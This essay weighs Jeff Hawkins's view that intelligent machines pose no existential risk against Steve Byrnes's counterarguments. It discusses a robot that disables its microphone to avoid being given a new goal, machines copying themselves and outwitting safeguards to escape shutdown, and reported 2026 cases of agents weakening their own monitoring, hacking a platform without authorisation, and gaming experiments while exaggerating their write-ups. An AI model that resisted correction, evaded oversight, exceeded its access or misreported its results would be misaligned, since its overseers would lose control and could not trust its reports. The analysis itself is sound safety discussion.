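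Another reader of the review suggested that the Judge could be a fairly complicated neural network, trained mainly to recognise patterns, which would not need motives of its own. This weakens the choice Byrnes offers between a Judge with no understanding and a Judge with its own agenda, though the reader did not think it removed all the risks. Byrnes was open to the idea but asked what the training data would be. Engineers would need something like thousands of examples of a machine accepting correction and thousands of a machine resisting it, and he did not know whether that would work.

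### Two ways for the goals to go wrong

The Judge's rule may differ from what the designers want, which alignment researchers call outer misalignment. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company. Shareholders threaten to sue unless its rule considers only the share price, counting a higher price as good and a lower one as bad. The machine makes sound business decisions for a year or two. As it learns more, it finds that it could satisfy the rule perfectly by hacking into the stock exchange and setting the price to infinity.

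In Byrnes's story, the machine goes on to cause a pandemic so that nobody can repair the exchange's computers. A reader can doubt that any machine could do this and still accept the point about the rule. A more obvious objection is that nobody sensible would choose share price as the only goal. Byrnes agrees, but asks what the goal should be and how to write it as code. Whatever the answer, a simple Judge will only roughly approximate it, and a capable machine may find plans that score well on the approximation but serve the real goal badly.

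Even a perfect rule would not be enough, because the Judge's learned values can stop matching it, a problem called inner misalignment. The Mars robot might learn to value oxygen machines because they help the colony, and then keep building them after the colony has all the oxygen it needs. The rule still favours helping the colony, but the stored value of an oxygen machine is out of date.

Byrnes uses Hawkins himself as an example of inner misalignment. Hawkins's old brain gave him his drives, but he has learned to value other things enough to work against them. A passage in *A Thousand Brains* is headed "How the neocortex can thwart the old brain", and Hawkins is in favour of thwarting it. Byrnes thinks it odd that Hawkins recommends this but sees no danger in giving machines a similar arrangement.

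In a later discussion, Byrnes denied that the neocortex has motives of its own. Someone may want to eat sweets and also want not to be the kind of person who eats sweets, and he thinks both desires probably draw on instincts from the brainstem. If so, a person who resists the sweets is still acting on a drive from the old brain that outweighed another. This should hardly reassure an engineer, because even though all the drives were built in, it would have been hard to predict from them what the person would do.

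### The robot that fetches coffee

Hawkins's last step is to claim that no one would design a machine to accept its first request and ignore the rest. Byrnes answers with computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that is asked to fetch coffee. Suppose the designers have made the robot want only to fetch the coffee.

Before the robot has finished, its owner walks over to ask for tea instead. The robot's model predicts that the robot will hear the request, its goal will change to tea, and the coffee will never arrive. The Judge has not yet received the new goal, so it still scores plans by whether they produce coffee, and it rejects this one. The model then generates another plan, in which the robot switches off its microphone. The Judge approves this plan because the robot would not hear the request, its goal would stay the same, and the coffee would arrive.

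This robot ignores its second request because of the first one, although nobody programmed it to do so. The same reasoning applies to many other goals, since a machine will usually fail to achieve its goal if someone switches it off or reprograms it. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give a machine the same reasons to preserve itself, keep its goals and gain resources. Byrnes notes that people generally credit the idea to the researcher Steve Omohundro.

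Hawkins told Fridman that intelligent machines will sometimes ignore commands because engineers will program them to, as they have programmed cars to brake before a collision. He ruled out a machine that ignores people because it has come up with goals of its own. The coffee robot is not programmed to ignore commands, and its only goal is the one its owner gave it.

He could still reply that coffee should never be the robot's only goal. A robot that wanted to do whatever its owner currently asked would have no reason to switch off its microphone, since hearing a new request would help it succeed. Byrnes agrees that designers should aim for something like this, but he doubts that they can install such a goal precisely and expects the process to be gradual and prone to error. If he is right, and most of the goals that designers might install by mistake lead to self-preservation, then careful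 and well-meaning people could build a dangerous machine. Both conditions are plausible, but the coffee robot shows only how the problem could arise, not how often it would.

Real systems have begun to provide evidence about this. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Nobody had asked for that, so a machine can interfere with human oversight without its designers intending it. However, the agents did not have Hawkins's design, in which the model of the world is separate and motives are added afterwards. OpenAI also thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence and has no satisfying explanation for it yet, so the incident is weak evidence for instrumental convergence in particular.

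### A machine that wants nothing

Hawkins's best defence is that engineers could leave out the Judge. They could build the equivalent of a neocortex, let it learn about the world, and then ask it questions. It would have no goal that they could specify wrongly, and no reason to resist being switched off. It could tell people how to build a Mars colony, and they could decide whether to follow the advice.

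Byrnes was once enthusiastic about this idea and spent a month or two on it. He came to think it was less safe than it looked, though he still regards it as a possible way forward. His main doubt is about how capable such a system would be. He thinks ideas in the brain compete, and that they gain strength both by predicting correctly and by leading to reward. Without reward, they would gain strength only by predicting correctly, which gives no basis for selecting among ideas that make themselves true. For example, "I will move my arm" and "I will keep my arm still" are each correct if the thought produces the action it predicts.

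This matters even in a machine that is not supposed to act, because choosing what to think about is a kind of action. People break hard problems into parts, try an approach and abandon it if it doesn't work. Byrnes thinks they learn these habits because the habits lead to reward. A system without reward could give answers that need no deliberation, as he thought the language model GPT-3 did, but it would struggle with problems that need a strategy. He presents this as a reason for scepticism and does not claim to have proved it.

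Byrnes also expects people to want robots and a world in which machines do the work, not just a machine that answers questions. He thinks governments and companies would agree to stop at machines that answer questions only if they had conclusive proof that machines with goals would cause a catastrophe.

Hawkins is a good example of what Byrnes expects. He told Fridman that he could imagine a thousand or ten thousand robot engineers preparing Mars for people, and intelligent machines carrying human knowledge across the galaxy. Those machines would need goals to do their work. The defence is a serious one for anyone content with a machine that only answers questions, but Hawkins has more ambitious uses in mind.

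In July 2021 Hawkins discussed AI risk and the alignment problem with the writer Sam Harris (2021), in *The Future of Intelligence*. He told Fridman afterwards that Harris had relied on intuition, whereas he himself knew what the machine he was building could and could not do. Software cannot add a new register, one of the small stores inside a computer's processor, and he thinks it is just as impossible for an artificial neocortex to develop its own desires. The comparison counts against the idea that desires appear from nowhere, but it does not address the coffee robot, which switches off its microphone without any change to its design. Hawkins was also describing a machine that did not exist. He hoped to build it within a few years, but Monty's 2025 tests covered only simulated household objects.

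These remarks do not answer Byrnes, who asks what code would make a robot build a Mars colony without resisting changes to its goals. Hawkins told Fridman that designers would have to put goals and safeguards into their machines, and called how to do this "a very interesting problem".

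## Could an intelligent machine escape human control, and what does Hawkins fear instead?

Hawkins has further arguments in case a machine somehow acquires a goal its owners dislike. He expects that engineers would have given it safeguards, that it could not gain enough power to stop people from switching it off, and that it could not outpace them by rapidly improving itself. If any of these claims holds firmly enough, a machine with bad goals might do harm but would not threaten humanity's survival.

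### Brakes and locks

As an example of a safeguard, Hawkins cites his car, which normally responds to the pedals but overrides him and brakes if it detects an obstacle ahead. He doubts that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require robots to protect and obey people, suit every machine. But he expects engineers to build in comparable safeguards, as they do with other products.

Byrnes supports safeguards but thinks the car is a poor comparison. Automatic braking is easier because a wall in the road does not try to defeat the sensor. He considers a safeguard that prevents a machine from copying itself, and asks how engineers would code it. An ordinary program might detect and block attempts to copy the machine's source code, but a machine with a reason to copy itself would be far more intelligent than the program and would look for a way to disable or outwit it. An intelligent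 safeguard would need motives of its own, just as an intelligent Judge would.

Byrnes would install the program anyway. He thinks it would help most while the machine was still learning and might do something dangerous by accident. For a highly intelligent machine, he sees two options. Engineers could give the machine motives that make it value the safeguard and even repair it if it broke, or they could try to make the safeguard unbreakable. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter and colleagues have proposed a scheme of the second kind. It uses air-tight boxes, laser interlocks and Faraday cages, which block radio signals, so that the machine could affect the world only through approved channels.

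A safeguard does not always have to be cleverer than whatever it restrains, just as a bank vault does not have to be cleverer than a burglar. Its effectiveness depends on how many ways there are around it. A sealed machine that only answers questions might have few ways around its safeguards. The thousands of robot engineers that Hawkins hopes to send to Mars would have many more, and their designers could not list them all in advance.

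### Seizing the world's resources

Hawkins says goal misalignment depends on two unlikely conditions. The machine must ignore later requests, and it must be able to prevent all human efforts to stop it. He thinks the second would require control of most of the world's communications, production and transport. He considers blackmail as a short cut, since a machine in charge of nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but points out that people already take precautions against one another. For example, no single person or organisation controls the whole internet, and launching a nuclear missile requires several people.

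In his story of the machine that runs a company, Byrnes suggests that it could manage with much less. While the shareholders enjoy its results, the machine copies itself around the internet and earns money. It pays freelancers to do strange little jobs, such as receiving packages and mixing chemicals, without telling them why. It also spreads disinformation so that nobody understands what is happening. It doesn't need to own a transport network because it can pay for deliveries.

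The plan could fail at many points. A freelancer might go to the police, or a bank might question the payments. Hawkins can fairly call the sequence improbable, but it undermines his claim about how much a machine would need to control, because avoiding shutdown could be much easier than running the world's infrastructure. The precautions he mentions also work only while people maintain them, and a company whose machine makes good decisions will be tempted to give it more authority.

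The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The hack is relevant to Hawkins's claim about resources because the agents gained access that nobody had given them, though they came nowhere near defeating all human efforts to stop them.

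### The debate with Sam Harris

In a July 2021 conversation with Hawkins, Harris argued that machines will think so much faster than people that even their makers will not understand what is going on inside them. He said that with so much complexity, there must be countless ways to stumble into grave danger, however careful the makers are.

According to a listener's account, datadoodle's *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, Hawkins agreed there was a risk but denied it was existential. He said the machines would have no old brain to make them hungry or afraid of death. He thought people who feared extinction were confusing intelligence with the way humans have treated animals and one another. To him, an intelligent machine would be more like a smart computer. He accepted that people could put bad things in it, just as they could make bad cars, but said "we don't do that."

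The listener was not reassured. Datadoodle replies that cultures always say such things about themselves until their norms fall away, and gives the example of Americans who used to accept election results. Datadoodle also asks what a machine would do if an order conflicted with a built-in rule to preserve itself. Logic alone may not settle such a conflict, because judges starting from the same short constitution can reach opposite conclusions.

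Hawkins and Harris were partly answering different questions. Hawkins was explaining why a machine would not want to harm people, while Harris was asking how people could control something they did not understand. A machine with no desires could still carry out a badly worded instruction in a way nobody foresaw. Hawkins could reply that people would notice the mistake and fix it, as they do with cars and computers. That is a good answer if the machine works slowly enough for them to notice.

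Hawkins did not dismiss the subject. He told Harris that he worried about it a lot and did not want "to do something stupid".

### Can a machine learn fast enough?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each machine designs a better one, possibly faster each time. Hawkins does not expect this to happen because he thinks intelligence depends on learning, and learning requires contact with the world. A faster processor may produce hypotheses sooner, but testing them still requires experiments, which take time.

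Hawkins gave examples of this kind of learning on Fridman's podcast. People learn a new house by walking from room to room, and a new phone app by touching things and seeing what happens. They also discover their mistakes this way. If the cap of a water bottle turned the opposite way from what he expected, he would be surprised, look more closely and update his model of the bottle.

In the same interview, however, he accepted that people can also learn from books, and a machine can read far more of them than any person. He also said a model lets people imagine the results of an action before they take it, as an architect can use a model house to check the view from a window. A machine with a very good model would therefore need fewer experiments.

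Hawkins is right that experiments limit how fast a machine can learn, but the limit varies by subject. A machine studying a drug's long-term effects might have to wait years for patients' results. In AI research, most experiments consist of training and testing software, so the main constraint is computing power. An intelligence explosion would depend first on AI research, one of the fields where Hawkins's argument is weakest.

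### Evidence from AI research in 2026

Two investigations published in autumn 2026 give some idea of how tight the limit is. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR reviewed performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

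These figures are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

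The time and cost of experiments, which Hawkins emphasises, also matter in attempts to interpret the result. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are equally important. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its report. Her model amounts to

R = √(L × C)

where R is the rate of progress in algorithms, L is the amount of labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. If C stays the same, four times as much labour produces only twice as much progress, because the researchers do not have enough computing power to test all their ideas.

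Cotra uses this to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. More computing power for training also improves models, so doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone would require the algorithms to improve roughly two to three times as fast. According to the formula, this would take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra suggests that the true figure may now be about ten, because discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

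Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes a smaller share of the acceleration to AI, less than half, after separately counting the increase in computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more of this computing power. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, in which progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is labour and C is computing power. Quadrupling labour alone would make progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both would make it four times as fast.

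In both formulas a shortage of experiments slows progress but never stops it. The fact that experiments take time therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion; Hawkins would also need to show that the slowdown is severe enough to prevent each improvement from speeding up the next.

A test by the research group Epoch AI is more favourable to him. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two AI models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper the models had not seen. In the paper's method, an AI model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processing time on graphics chips and no internet access.

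On a generous assessment, Sol's method produced 35% of the gain from the human method. But it made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this and excluding improvements that broke the rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models reran almost identical experiments so that random variation would make their results look better, and both exaggerated in their write-ups how new their methods were. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised details of the paper, scored higher but still did not match the paper's result. This suggests the models had trouble both inventing ideas and carrying them out.

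The two findings are compatible because METR studied people working with AI, while Epoch tested AI working alone on a single problem. An explosion driven by machines alone would require them to do the whole job, which the models Epoch tested could not do. But Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

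Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. Hawkins may still be right that there will be no intelligence explosion, but the need for experiments has not stopped AI from speeding up its own development.

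### Self-replication and human misuse

Hawkins has long worried more about machines that can copy themselves than about machines that can think. At a Silicon Valley event in 2014, he said that AI was not inherently dangerous but that the ability to self-replicate was, according to an EE Times report quoted in steve.blog's *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014). A virus, for example, has no intelligence but can kill millions of people because each copy can produce many more.

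In the book, Hawkins says that a machine will want to copy itself only if people design it to. Byrnes disagrees. He thinks a machine could want to copy itself because that would help it achieve another goal, which is also why the coffee robot switches off its microphone. If someone switched off one copy, another could carry on. Software is also much easier to copy than a robot. If Byrnes is right, giving an intelligent machine an ordinary goal could lead to the self-replicating machines that Hawkins fears.

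Hawkins also fears what people might do. The old brain's drives helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but people have since used the neocortex to invent technology powerful enough to destroy civilisation. Those drives could now turn a quarrel between two groups into a nuclear war.

False beliefs make this worse. Someone who is wrong about a water bottle will find out when they open it, but most people cannot test a claim about vaccines or the climate for themselves. They depend on what others tell them, so their model of the world can stay wrong for years. Hawkins and Harris also discussed the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement after hearing it repeatedly.

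These fears are hard to reconcile with Hawkins's confidence about AI. If human drives are dangerous when people have powerful technology, they should also be dangerous when people have intelligent machines. A dictator could use an obedient machine with no desires of its own to design weapons or spread false beliefs. Hawkins accepts that people could misuse AI, but even if he is right that a machine has no motives, this would not prevent misuse, and the machine's obedience would make it easier.

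### A backup of human knowledge

Hawkins takes the possibility of human extinction seriously enough to plan for it. In *A Thousand Brains* he proposes storing human knowledge where it could outlast humanity, whether on Earth, in orbit or in deep space, and sending signals to tell other civilisations that the store exists. As Fridman summarises it, the main message would be that we were once here.

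The proposal assumes that knowledge is worth preserving even if no humans are left to use it. Hawkins treats knowledge as humanity's most important achievement, and he imagines intelligent machines carrying it across the galaxy. Fridman would rather send recordings of conscious experience, above all of love, because he assumes that an alien civilisation would already have better science than ours. Others may think a backup would do little to make up for the loss of everyone alive and all future generations.

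Fridman thinks aliens would probably not notice the store, let alone be able to interpret it. According to Hawkins's own theory, people understand the word "cup" through models they have built by seeing and handling cups, so a reader with a different body and no experience of Earth might make little sense of an encyclopaedia. Readers might need to learn about our world from the store before they could understand what we knew.

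### What Hawkins has changed his mind about

Hawkins's timetable has changed much more than his view of the danger. At the 2014 event, he expected to finish reverse engineering the neocortex in less than five years. By about 2020, according to Byrnes, he guessed it would take up to twenty.

In 2015 Hawkins published an essay, "The Terminator Is Not Coming", on the technology site Recode. In the book he supported that conclusion with a more detailed theory of the neocortex and replied to the argument about goal misalignment. In his interviews with Harris and Fridman later in 2021, he still held that intelligence was harmless without dangerous drives or instructions.

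Since 2024 anyone has been able to download software based on Hawkins's theory. Ahmad promised that Numenta would watch how people used it. That is reasonable for software that recognises household objects, but monitoring alone would be a weak safeguard if the software ever became as capable as Hawkins hopes.
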